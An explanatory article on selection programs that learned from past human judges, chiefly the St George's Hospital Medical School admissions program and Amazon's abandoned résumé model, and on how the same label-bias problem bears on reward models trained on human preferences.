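# Selection algorithms that copied the biases of past human judges, and what they show about reward models

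## What does it mean for a program to learn from past judges?

Colleges, employers and lenders often have more applicants than places, and many use software to sort them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls these choices "screening decisions", in which someone picks people from a pool of candidates to serve a particular goal, such as finding the students with the most academic potential. Statistical scoring of people predates computers. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame 2020) recounts that sociologists proposed regression analysis for parole decisions in Illinois in the 1920s and 1930s, and that credit bureaus widely adopted statistical scoring from the 1960s.

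Some selection software is designed to make the decisions that earlier human selectors would have made, using their past decisions as the pattern to match. One example is the admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the program relied on earlier decisions that had discriminated against women and minority applicants. Others are a résumé model that Amazon built and abandoned, and GRADE, a system for doctoral admissions at the University of Texas at Austin. Developers of AI chatbots use a related method. They record which responses people prefer, fit a model to those preferences, and use that model to train the chatbot.

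### One pile of applications, two labels

Imagine a college that receives 1,000 applications for a three-year course. Each file holds grades, an essay, a list of activities and a teacher's letter. Two admissions tutors read the files and invite 200 applicants to interview. The college admits 100 of the 200, and 85 of those go on to pass the course. Its records then look like this:

| Applicants | Number | What the tutors decided | What happened later |
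|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, passed the course | 85 | interviewed | passed |
| Admitted, did not pass | 15 | interviewed | did not pass |
| Interviewed, not admitted | 100 | interviewed | unknown |
| Never interviewed | 800 | not interviewed | unknown |

The college now wants a program to read next year's files, and somebody has to choose what it should predict. A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, and either of the last two columns could supply it. The third column holds decision labels, which record what a judge decided. A program trained on them estimates how likely these tutors would have been to interview an applicant. The fourth column holds outcome labels, which record what happened afterwards. A program trained on outcome labels estimates how likely an applicant is to pass.

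Decision labels are easier to collect than outcome labels. The college has 1,000 decision labels on the day the tutors finish reading, whereas outcome labels take three years to arrive and cover only 100 people. Nobody knows how the other 900 would have done. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes are known only for the people earlier judges selected.

People also fall back on past decisions for a deeper reason, which is that they can't check an admissions decision the way they can check a weather forecast against the weather. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, starts from this difficulty, so it measures how far reviewers respond to a score without presuming that any decision is the correct one. Colleges also want more than students who pass their courses. The textbook chapter *When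 is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that admissions officers look for varied interests and a capacity to contribute to the wider community. A college that ranked applicants only by predicted grades would favor those who take easy classes.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) fitted models to both kinds of label, using 88,666 job applications to a large American company whose recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. One model predicted whom the recruiters would interview, and another predicted who would be hired if interviewed. Among interviewed applicants, those with high scores on the hiring model were much more likely to be hired. Scores on the interview model had almost no relation to hiring, and the relation was slightly negative. The choice of label can therefore matter a great deal even when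 the applications are the same.

The hiring model would not have ended unequal treatment, however. Li and colleagues calculated that it would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4% to 4.2%. Its label was also less factual than "passed the course" appears to be, because being hired depended on a vote by the company's own interviewers and on the applicant saying yes. Even the imaginary college's "passed" depends on whoever marked the exams. Many labels that look like outcomes depend partly on someone's judgment. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* even describes many attempts to predict seemingly objective targets as the replication of human judgment in disguise.

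### Judges, bias and noise

The two tutors are selectors, meaning people or programs that decide which applicants go forward. If the college uses their decisions to build a program, the tutors also become raters, meaning people whose recorded scores or choices serve as training data. They may never have expected this when they read the files. A program fitted to reproduce the decisions of particular past judges is a model of the judges. Two other tutors would have labeled the same 1,000 files differently, which would have produced a different program.

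Suppose 500 of the applicants are men and 500 are women, and the two groups are equally good. The tutors interview 120 men and 80 women. If that gap reflects a lasting tendency rather than a one-year fluke, the tutors are biased. Bias here means a systematic difference in how judges score cases that are equal in the quality they are supposed to judge.

The example assumes that the two groups' files are equally strong. In a real pile, a gap of 120 to 80 would not be enough to show bias, since one group might have had stronger files. Researchers get around this with a counterfactual test, in which they change one attribute of a case, leave the rest as it was, and see whether the score changes. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers job applications that were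 identical except for the name. Applications with names such as Lakisha or Jamal drew significantly fewer callbacks than those with names such as Emily or Greg.

Noise is unsystematic variation in judgments. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give the example of a doctor or a judge who decides the same kind of case differently in the morning and in the afternoon, or on a Monday and a Wednesday. If the college's tutors reread the whole pile a month later, noise would change perhaps 60 of their 1,000 decisions, some in an applicant's favor and some against. The bias would remain, and the tutors would again interview about 120 men and 80 women, though not quite the same ones.

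Kahneman used the word bias more broadly. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, he defined it as the average error in judgments. By that definition, the tutors would be biased if they undervalued all 1,000 applicants by the same amount. That would be an error, but it wouldn't change how the applicants ranked. The trouble with selection programs has mostly been unequal treatment, so the narrower sense is more useful here.

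A program that learns from past judges can be more consistent than they were and still copy their biases. It gives the same file the same score every time. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* counts this as a real advantage and notes that a model fitted to many teachers' grades can smooth out some of the variation among them. The same chapter warns that learning from past decisions runs an obvious risk of replicating, and even exaggerating, whatever was objectionable in them. A college that replaced inconsistent tutors with such a program could therefore score applicants more consistently and still treat women no better than before.

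### Agreement rates and proxies

To test whether a program has learned its job, the college would probably run it on files the tutors have already judged and count the matches. The agreement rate is the share of files on which the program and the tutors reach the same decision. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 files, the rate is 90%.

That figure can mislead, because a program that rejected everybody would match the tutors on all 800 of the applicants they turned down, and so would score 80% without reading any files. A program also can't be expected to match the tutors' decisions perfectly if the tutors themselves would change 60 of them on a second reading. Researchers often report agreement between humans for this reason. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) gives a typical comparison. A language model used to label steps of reasoning matched human labels on 75%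 of a sample, while the humans matched one another on 88%. The paper treats this as substantial agreement and as support for the quality of the labels.

An agreement rate doesn't measure whether the humans were right. A program that matched the tutors on every file would have an agreement rate of 100% and would interview 120 men and 80 women.

The college might try to prevent this by deleting each applicant's name and sex before fitting the program. But the files would still contain proxies, features that carry information about sex, race or another protected characteristic without naming it. An applicant may have attended a girls' school or captained a women's hockey team, and a teacher's letter may refer to "her" essay. If the tutors tended to reject women, a program can match their decisions more closely by marking down files with such features. This can happen without anyone intending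 it, because the fitting procedure uses whatever features help to predict the label.

Real applications contain a great deal of this information. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, left out the field for gender, and converted the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers commonly used to represent documents in statistical models. They then tried to predict each applicant's gender from the embeddings. Given one man and one woman chosen at random, their model would correctly tell which was which 99.6% of the time. They also found that traces of gender often remain in the embeddings after the obviously gendered words are blanked out, so this defence is weaker than it sounds.

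### Rules written by hand and weights fitted by machine

A program can learn from past judges without machine learning. A programmer at the college could read the old files and write a points system by hand that gives ten points for each top grade and five for a warm letter, and offers an interview to anyone above sixty. The programmer would run it on last year's applications, see where it differed from the tutors' decisions, change the points and try again. After enough rounds, the program would agree with the tutors most of the time.

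Machine learning automates the adjusting. The programmer supplies the files and the labels, and a fitting procedure sets the weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts. The procedure repeatedly compares the program's predictions with the tutors' decisions and shifts the weights to reduce the mismatch. It can handle thousands of features where a person might manage twenty, but the resulting weights are often much harder to read than a list of points. In both cases, the numbers are in the program because they reproduce what the tutors did.

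This separates both methods from software that merely applies a policy. If the college requires every applicant to have passed mathematics and a programmer codes that rule, the program applies the college's policy and uses no past decisions. Copying decisions also differs from the approach of expert systems, popular some decades ago, whose builders tried to encode the reasoning that people used. That approach failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reach a judgment, according to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, and it gave way to collecting labeled examples and letting an algorithm work out how to predict the labels.

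The newer approach doesn't need explanations, but the program can arrive at the judges' decisions in a way the judges would reject. The chapter's example is an essay-grading model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. Good essays tend to have it, so the model's grades may be close to the teachers', but the model can't reliably tell whether an essay is logical or factually correct. A program that copies past decisions may therefore reproduce the judges' faults without all of their good sense.

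### From applications to AI responses

A reward model scores an AI system's responses by how well people would like them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model, the type of program behind a chatbot, to answer users' questions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict their choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, produces new responses, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to produce more high-scoring responses. Because the reward model stands in for people, developers need much less direct human input, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

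In the terms of the college example, the people who compare responses are raters, "response A preferred" is a decision label, and the reward model is a model of the judges. Like the college, its developers have no independent measure of what they want. Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting preferences, since nobody can write down a precise formula for a good response. The labels are also relative in both cases. An interview at the college means that an applicant looked better than most of that year's applicants, and a preferred response is only better than the one it was compared with, so both responses may be wrong.

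In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) classify distorted human preferences as label bias, the same problem that three of them had studied in admissions. When they trained standard reward models on preference labels with a gender bias, the models largely reproduced that bias.

The two also differ in ways that could weaken the comparison. Selection programs sort applications that other people wrote, while a reward model shapes the policy whose responses it scores, so any error in the scores can influence what the policy writes later. Some raters are AI models, and according to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preferences used to train the latest systems is unknown. For some tasks, developers can also avoid preferences altogether. In mathematics, they can train on whether an answer is correct, which is closer to an outcome label.

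Both kinds of system nonetheless take past human judgments as the standard of correctness. How much we can learn about reward models from the failures of selection programs depends largely on where the bias came from. If it came from the labels, a reward model fitted to biased labels faces the same danger, however different its technology. We can learn much less if the bias came from something peculiar to one program, such as a crude points system or files that left out relevant information.

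## What did the admissions program at St George's do?

The program at St George's Hospital Medical School predates the résumé model and GRADE by decades, and its bias is easier to trace because one man wrote its rules by hand. Before the school relied on the rules, he compared their results with the decisions of the colleagues he was imitating.

The school had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. Staff read their application forms, which came through the Universities' Central Council on Admissions (UCCA), the national body that handled university applications. They invited about a quarter of the applicants to interview, and roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer. These figures come from *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial by Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson in the British Medical Journal. They imply about 500 interviews and 350 offers. The school made more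 offers than it had places because some applicants would miss the grades they needed and others would go elsewhere. Getting an interview raised an applicant's chance of an offer from less than one in five to about seven in ten. A later account, IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, gives the number of applicants as 2,500 but reports the same proportions.

### Copying the panel

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the forms. This took a lot of time, and in the 1970s he began writing a program to do it. He studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants, then wrote rules to mimic them. His main motive was to save time, according to IEEE Spectrum. He also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors by evaluating every applicant in exactly the same way.

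He adjusted a points system by hand, as in the college example. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, he kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a "90-95% correlation" with those of the selection panel. That year both the program and the human assessors graded the applicants. The school's administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

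Accounts of the case differ on what the 90 to 95% figure measures. The editorial and *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), an article for Times Higher Education, call it a correlation. IEEE Spectrum and the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* column describe it as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a high one would mean that the program ranked applicants in nearly the same order as the panel. An agreement rate of 90% would be less impressive than it sounds, since a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel in 75% of cases at this school. The editorial mentions "gradings", which suggests that the panel gave scores and makes a correlation somewhat more likely.

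Sources also differ on when the school used the program. The London Review of Books column gives a start date of 1979, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* gives 1982 to 1986. The 1979 date probably refers to the trial and the 1982 date to full use.

### Guessing race from a surname

The program used applicants' race, although the UCCA form didn't ask about it. The school inferred race from each applicant's surname and place of birth. The program sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", and the person who typed in each application answered an on-screen question about the applicant's ethnicity.

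Somebody at St George's had decided that the program should take account of race and, because the form left race out, had used the surname as a proxy. This was a deliberate choice, not a pattern that a fitting procedure had found in the data.

A surname was a fairly good guide to an applicant's ethnic origin. *Identifying medical school applicants from ethnic minorities* (McManus, Maitlis and Richards, 1990) compared guesses based on surname or place of birth with the ethnic origin that applicants reported. Surnames correctly identified 84% of the applicants from ethnic minorities and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Place of birth identified only 33% of the minority applicants and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. If the guesses at St George's were about as accurate, the program missed some minority applicants who had European surnames and penalized a few white applicants who had foreign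 ones.

The editorial rejects one possible defence of using names, that they gave a rough check on whether an applicant spoke good English. The inquiry concerned only people who had applied on UCCA forms, and the editorial says they would all have had a good command of the language. It accepts that poor English was a real problem among some overseas doctors, but calls a foreign name an inefficient test even for them.

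### The warnings

Several people at the school had a chance to stop the program before 1986. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer there, wrote in a blog post more than thirty years later that a senior committee had reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and had seen nothing wrong.

According to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review took place a few years into the program's use, after some staff became concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. The reviewers noticed rules that gave weight to an applicant's name and place of birth. Franglen assured them that he had derived these rules from data on earlier admissions, and that they would have only a marginal effect. He was probably right about where the rules came from, but this was a poor defence because the earlier admissions could themselves have been unfair. The inquiry's figures later showed that the effect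 was more than marginal.

In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator who used the program to process applications, raised concerns about discrimination. According to a confidential internal memo that Collier quotes, Evans's line manager told him to keep the matter private, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". The manager doubted that Collier, who had worked on racial discrimination for years, would follow the right procedures.

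According to Younge, St George's said that it had no idea the program contained a racial element, and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program. This is hard to reconcile with the review that IEEE Spectrum describes, and harder still with the memo about Evans. It may be true of many staff, since the official inquiry found that many had no idea what the program contained. *A Blot on the Profession* reports that the inquiry criticized those who did know for failing to report the bias. Evans, at least, had reported it to his manager.

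Collier did not know what the program contained. When he interviewed applicants, he saw a handwritten number on each form and guessed that it was the score used to decide whom to invite. He wrote four letters to the dean, Richard West, asking how the school selected its students, and received one reply, which did not answer his concerns. West also told Collier in a corridor that he would not understand the program and that everything was under close review.

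### Nineteen and thirty-seven

In November 1986 Collier walked past an open door and saw Evans entering applications. Evans invited him in, and Collier noticed the questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the applicant they were looking at as male and Caucasian, then as female and non-Caucasian. The first version scored 19 and the second scored 37. Higher scores were worse in this program, and Evans explained that the school would interview the applicant with 19 and reject the one with 37.

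This was a counterfactual test, but because Collier had changed sex and race together, it could not show how much each contributed to the 18-point gap. The later inquiry found that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and that being a woman worsened it by 3 points on average. These add up to 18, and they fit what Evans told Collier at the time, that the program counted race much more heavily than sex. The two sets of figures clearly describe the same rules, though the exact match may be partly luck, since the 3 points were an average, and Collier wrote his account long after the inquiry had published its findings.

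These penalty points made an interview less likely, but the sources differ on how the program applied them. IEEE Spectrum says the program subtracted them from an applicant's score, which would make a high score good. Collier watched the program run, and his account implies that it added them.

The fixed penalty changed the decision only for applicants whose scores would otherwise have been up to 15 points below the cutoff for an interview, or up to 18 points below for a woman with a non-European name. The cutoff lay somewhere between 19 and 37. Applicants with very low scores still got an interview with the extra points, and those with very high scores would have missed out anyway.

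The inquiry estimated that the program's bias may have kept as many as 60 applicants a year from getting an interview. The editorial gives this as the yearly figure for sex and race together, while Younge applies it to non-Caucasian applicants alone, in a single year. Both present it as an upper estimate.

Sixty people are 3% of the 2,000 applicants but equal to 12% of the 500 interviews. The program probably affected an even larger share of minority applicants. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) reports that about 23% of applicants to British medical schools in 1986 had non-European surnames. If St George's had a similar mix, about 460 of its applicants had such names. If nearly all of the 60 came from this group, the program denied interviews to about one in eight of those 460.

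### The inquiry and its remedies

While Collier was still at the screen, Franglen came in and asked what he was doing. Collier told him the program was illegal and had to stop immediately, and by Collier's account, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse."

Collier took the matter to Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at St George's who had long worked with him on racial discrimination. The next day they wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act, and sent copies to the Equal Opportunities Commission and the dean. IEEE Spectrum dates the complaint to December 1986 and says the two men had heard about the internal review. Collier says he came upon the program by chance, and his account is probably more reliable because he was there.

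In February 1988 the commission concluded that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. It could have served a formal notice requiring the school to stop, but decided not to. *A Blot on the Profession* notes that the school had cooperated fully and taken steps to prevent a recurrence. The school scrapped the program and tried to contact people it might have harmed. It offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected, a small number compared with an estimate of up to 60 lost interviews a year.

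The commission's recommendations covered other schools as well:

- All staff who take part in a selection process that uses a computer program are responsible for finding out what the program contains.
- Schools should train their selectors to notice discrimination and guard against it.
- At least two people should share responsibility for each stage of selection.
- The UCCA form should ask applicants about their racial origin.

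The reason for the last of these was that no school could check its own record without knowing who had applied. The number of minority students at a school means little unless the school also knows how many minority applicants it turned away. UCCA began collecting the information in the autumn of 1989, and McManus and colleagues credit the change to the inquiry and earlier research.

Both complainants suffered professionally for speaking out. Colleagues ostracized Collier and told him he had forfeited any chance of becoming a professor, but he became one several years later and eventually received a public apology. *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* (Gulliver, 2019) recounts that Burke's role as a consultant at St George's shrank and that he never received a professorship.

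### Did the program add any bias of its own?

*A Blot on the Profession* concludes from the 1979 comparison that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system", and later writers have often repeated this conclusion. If this is right, St George's is a very clean example of copied bias.

Franglen's method supports the claim, because he set out to imitate the panel, and no account suggests that he wanted to treat anyone worse than his colleagues did. But the 90 to 95% match is weaker evidence than the editorial implies. If it was an agreement rate, the program and the panel disagreed on 5 to 10% of forms. If 60 people lost interviews to 60 others because of the bias, removing the penalties from the program would have changed its decisions on 120 of 2,000 forms, or 6%. A difference of that size is hard to detect when the program and the panel already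 disagree about as often. Franglen could therefore have made the penalty for a non-European name noticeably larger or smaller than the panel's and still have reported a close match.

St George's had a much higher share of students with non-European names than most other London medical schools, which seems at first to count against the claim that the panel was biased. Burke and Collier had surveyed 11 London medical schools, using the names of students who took their final exams in 1982, 1983 and 1984. When they were unsure about a name, they counted it as European. The non-European share was 12% at St George's and 5% at Westminster Medical School. It was highest at the Royal Free, at 14% according to Gulliver and 16% according to other accounts.

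However, British medical courses usually take five years or more, so most of the students in this survey would have entered the school by 1979, before the program took over the screening. The survey therefore reflects the human assessors' choices and can't show that the program was fair. It doesn't show that the assessors were fair either, because nobody knew how many people with non-European names had applied. The editorial presented the comparison as more worrying than reassuring, because it raised the question of what was happening at schools with fewer minority students.

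Students could also enter the school through clearing, the scheme that fills leftover places once exam results are known, which depended less on the first screening. Younge reported that 37% of non-Caucasian students had entered this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. Many had earned the grades and got in late. This helps explain how the school could turn minority applicants away at the first stage and still have a student body that looked diverse.

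National studies offer a better test, because they compare applicants with similar qualifications. McManus, Richards and Maitlis (1989), in *Prospective study of the disadvantage of people from ethnic minority groups*, followed people who applied in 1986, the last year St George's used the program, and who had named another London school, St Mary's, among their choices. From exam grades and application dates, McManus and colleagues predicted that 35.6% of the minority applicants would win a place somewhere, but only 27.3% did. Among white applicants, 49.6% won a place, slightly more than the predicted 47.8%. The study did not find differences between schools in how minority applicants fared, so the disadvantage does not appear to have been unique to St George's.

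The larger study by McManus and colleagues looked at 6,901 people who applied in 1990, after St George's had scrapped the program. It covered 68% of all home applicants to British medical schools. After allowing for qualifications and other factors, the researchers found that white applicants' odds of acceptance were 1.46 times those of minority applicants. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a white applicant had a 50% chance, a minority applicant with a similar record would have had about 41%. The disadvantage had been larger for the 1986 applicants, for whom the equivalent ratio was 2.7, which would have meant a chance of about 27%.

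The same study tested which feature of an applicant best predicted rejection, comparing ethnic origin, surname, place of birth, parents' and grandparents' places of birth, and the age at which the applicant had learned English. A non-European surname was the best predictor, and once the researchers had taken it into account, ethnic origin made no further difference. They concluded that selectors were using surnames to identify minority applicants and discriminate against them. They suspected that most of this happened at shortlisting, and recommended that schools receive the forms without names. Franglen had automated this stage with a program that used surname as its main clue, and human selectors elsewhere were apparently doing something similar.

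Twelve of the 28 medical schools showed a statistically significant disadvantage for applicants with non-European surnames. At 15 of the other 16, the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. Selectors may still have seen something in the forms that the researchers could not measure, such as a weak personal statement or a lukewarm reference. McManus (1998), in *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997*, acknowledges this problem and warns that a statistical disadvantage does not prove discrimination in the legal sense. That later study had no data on surnames, but it again found minority applicants at a disadvantage at certain schools. Weak statements or references cannot easily explain the 1990 surname result, because they would have had to be more closely associated with an applicant's surname than with ethnic origin.

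National studies of people who applied in 1981, 1986 and 1990 found no sign that medical schools discriminated against women, but the program at St George's penalized women by 3 points on average. The school's panel may have been harsher on women than most selectors, in which case the program copied a local prejudice. Franglen may also have misread what his colleagues were doing. The editorial's claim is therefore well supported for race, at least as to the direction of the bias, but much less certain for sex.

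### What the program changed

Even if the program was on average no more biased than the panel, it may have rejected different people. Suppose that half the assessors added 30 points for a non-European name and the other half added none, so that the average penalty was 15, the same as the program's. Applicants who would otherwise have cleared the cutoff by 10 or 20 points had an even chance with the panel, depending on who read the form. The program would always reject the 10-point applicant and interview the 20-point one. The accounts do not record how much the St George's assessors differed. If they did differ, the consistency that Franglen wanted would have helped some minority applicants and left others with no chance.

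From 1982 the program also used a single set of weights, based on one man's rules, to decide who got through the first stage. Several assessors had shared the reading before, so a less prejudiced one could at least treat some of the forms fairly. The assessors now no longer produced their own gradings, so nobody could compare the program's results with theirs. Nationally, the disadvantage for minority applicants fell considerably between 1986 and 1990, which suggests that human selectors can change their habits within a few years. The program, however, would change only if somebody rewrote it. Franglen's remark that it used to be worse may mean that he had already reduced the penalties, but no account explains what he meant.

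The program also made discrimination much easier to prove. Burke and Collier's survey of surnames had raised a strong suspicion, but McManus and colleagues point out that such figures could not establish discrimination because they did not compare students with equivalent qualifications. Making that comparison for human selectors took thousands of application forms and a statistical model with 30 variables, and the result was still open to argument. At St George's, Collier needed only one applicant and two scores. IEEE Spectrum suggests that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program. When a reader of his blog remarked that such things had happened in many public institutions, Collier replied that at St George's the part played by racist people "was quantified".

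That evidence was of little use while the people who could see it stayed silent or had no power to act. Evans had been able to see the effect of changing an applicant's race since at least 1984. Interviewers saw only a number on a form, and many staff regarded the program as beyond question, according to IEEE Spectrum. The commission responded by demanding that everyone involved know what a selection program contains. The school used the program's rules for four years, though they were simple enough for a junior administrator to explain in a few minutes.

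## What did Amazon's résumé model learn, and from what?

Amazon's résumé model is more famous than the program at St George's, but there is much less evidence about it. No official inquiry examined it, and almost every later account is based on one Reuters article, Jeffrey Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relied on five unnamed people who knew the project.

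### Five hundred models

Amazon began the work in 2014, shortly before its workforce more than tripled. A team that grew to about a dozen people at its Edinburgh engineering office worked on software to search the web for people worth recruiting. One source told Dastin that the company wanted an engine that would pick the five people to hire from 100 résumés. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon.

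Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The team taught each one to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code.

By 2015 Amazon had realized that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and they marked down graduates of two women's colleges. One source added that they favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". These preferences apparently came from the data, unlike the rules that Franglen wrote by hand at St George's.

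Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. The sources said the programs might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways, since a résumé contains many other proxies, but they did not say that anyone had found such discrimination after the edits. Rachel Goodman's 2018 article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, goes further and says Amazon stopped when it became clear that the problem would not go away.

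The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which the sources blamed on faults in the underlying data. The results were almost random, so the tool would have been of little use to recruiters even if it had treated men and women alike. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

### How far to trust the account

Five sources are a reasonable basis for a news story, though the claim about verbs comes from only one person. Amazon declined to comment on the technology's problems and did not deny that the models were biased. But Dastin gives no figures for the size of the penalties or the number of models that had them. Collier could quantify the penalty at St George's, whereas nobody outside Amazon knows whether the word "women's" lowered an applicant's rating by two stars or a tiny fraction of one.

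It is also unclear whether the tool harmed anyone. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Both statements could be true if recruiters used the tool to find people to approach, then judged them by other means. The tool could still have harmed women, because recruiters might never have contacted those it ranked low.

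Dastin reports only that the tool gave lower ratings to people who had attended women's colleges, but later accounts often go further. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) says that the tool rejected women, and *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) says that it filtered out people who had attended women's colleges.

### The missing label

Dastin writes that Amazon's models learned to vet applicants "by observing patterns in resumes" but does not say what label marked a résumé as good or bad in the training data. This is the largest gap in the story, and later writers have filled it in different ways, often without noticing.

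Many assume that the models copied recruiters' choices. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* calls the case a textbook example of a machine that emulated human behavior and "ended up as prejudiced as the people it replaced". *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) says the model had learned from historical hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Other accounts suggest that the models favored people who resembled past applicants, whether or not Amazon had hired them. This is the most literal reading of Dastin's wording, and he explains the bias only by saying that most of the résumés came from men. Goodman and the White House describe a tool that favored people who resembled Amazon's existing employees.

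These readings have quite different implications, which an invented example can make clear. Suppose that 1,000 people have applied for a technical job, 800 men and 200 women, all equally good on average. Fifty of the women have the word "women's" on their résumés. The company hires 100 people, and its recruiters may be fair or may favor men:

| | Fair recruiters | Recruiters who favor men |
|---|---|---|
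| Men hired | 80 of 800 (10%) | 88 of 800 (11%) |
| Women hired | 20 of 200 (10%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Hired with "women's" on the résumé | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Men's share of all applicants | 80% | 80% |
| Men's share of people hired | 80% | 88% |

A model trained to copy recruiters' choices compares the applicants they chose with those they turned down. If the recruiters are fair and hire 10% of all applicants, they also hire 10% of those with "women's" on their résumés. The word then doesn't help predict the decision, so the model doesn't learn to penalize it, even if most applicants are men. If the recruiters favor men, the word predicts rejection, and the model copies their bias by learning to penalize it.

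Even here, a penalty would not prove that the recruiters were biased. With only 50 relevant résumés, fair recruiters would choose two or fewer of those applicants about one time in nine by chance. Amazon had split its data among 500 models, so some may have learned from very few women. But chance should also have led some models to favor the word, and the sources mentioned only penalties.

**Resemblance to past applicants.** A model could instead score résumés highly when they resemble those the company usually receives. Four fifths of the applicants in the example are men, so words that men use are typical and "women's" is unusual. The model could penalize the word even if the recruiters were perfectly fair, because it would not use their decisions. The bias would come from the mix of applicants and the engineers' choice to reward resemblance, not from copying past judges.

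A model trained to find résumés resembling those of people hired learns only from the 100 successful applicants. Men make up 80% of them if the recruiters are fair and 88% if they are not. The model could therefore favor men in either case, though probably more strongly if the recruiters did too. Goodman argues that software told to find more résumés like those of a mostly male workforce is virtually guaranteed to reproduce that workforce's demographics. This is broadly right, but it leaves open how much of the bias came from recruiters and how much from the applicant pool.

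A company can hire mostly men without hiring men at a higher rate than women, as the fair recruiters in the example do. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) blame "unequal hiring rates" for Amazon's problem, but the reason they give is that the company had mostly hired men for technical roles. To find out whether Amazon's hiring rates were unequal, we would need to know how many women applied for technical jobs and how many of them it hired. According to the Reuters article, Amazon did not disclose the gender breakdown of its technical workforce.

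A lower hiring rate for women could have more than one cause. Weerts and colleagues point out that past hiring decisions may poorly reflect how good candidates were, which is the problem of biased judges. They also suggest that women may have been discouraged from technical careers, leaving fewer suitable female candidates. A model trained on the decisions could learn to penalize women in either case.

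### Which reading fits best?

The reported details do not show which reading is correct. The low weight on common skills fits a model that copied recruiters' choices, because a skill nearly everyone has can't distinguish those chosen from those rejected. But engineers who compare documents for similarity also commonly discount words that appear in most of them. The credit for "executed" fits all three readings. Men may have used the word more and been hired more often, or the word may have been typical of a mostly male set of résumés.

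The team originally wanted to find candidates on the web, which is some evidence that its models scored people by their resemblance to known applicants or employees. No recruiter had yet accepted or rejected the people the software found, because they had not applied, so comparing them with known applicants or employees would have been a natural way to start. The team could still have trained a model on decisions about past applicants and then used it on people who had not applied. With 500 models, it may also have tried more than one kind of label.

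The near-random results are harder to explain if the models copied the recruiters successfully. Amazon's recruiters presumably turned down most people who were plainly unqualified, so a good model of their decisions should have done the same, but the sources said that Amazon's models often recommended such people. The models may have copied the recruiters badly, learning a preference for men but missing most of what the recruiters knew about the jobs, or they may not have been trained to copy them at all. No account of the Amazon project compares the models' choices with the recruiters', as Franglen compared his program's choices with his panel's.

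The case is therefore good evidence that a program can detect signs of an applicant's sex in résumés and use them against women without anyone telling it to. It is much weaker evidence that a program copied the prejudices of particular judges, although people usually describe it that way. If Amazon's models learned mainly from the mix of people who applied, we can learn little from their failure about reward models, which learn from raters' judgments.

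### Learning from good employees

In 2018 one of Dastin's sources said that a new Amazon team in Edinburgh was trying again to automate screening, this time with a focus on diversity. Amazon still used a much weaker version of the old engine for simple tasks such as removing duplicate candidate profiles.

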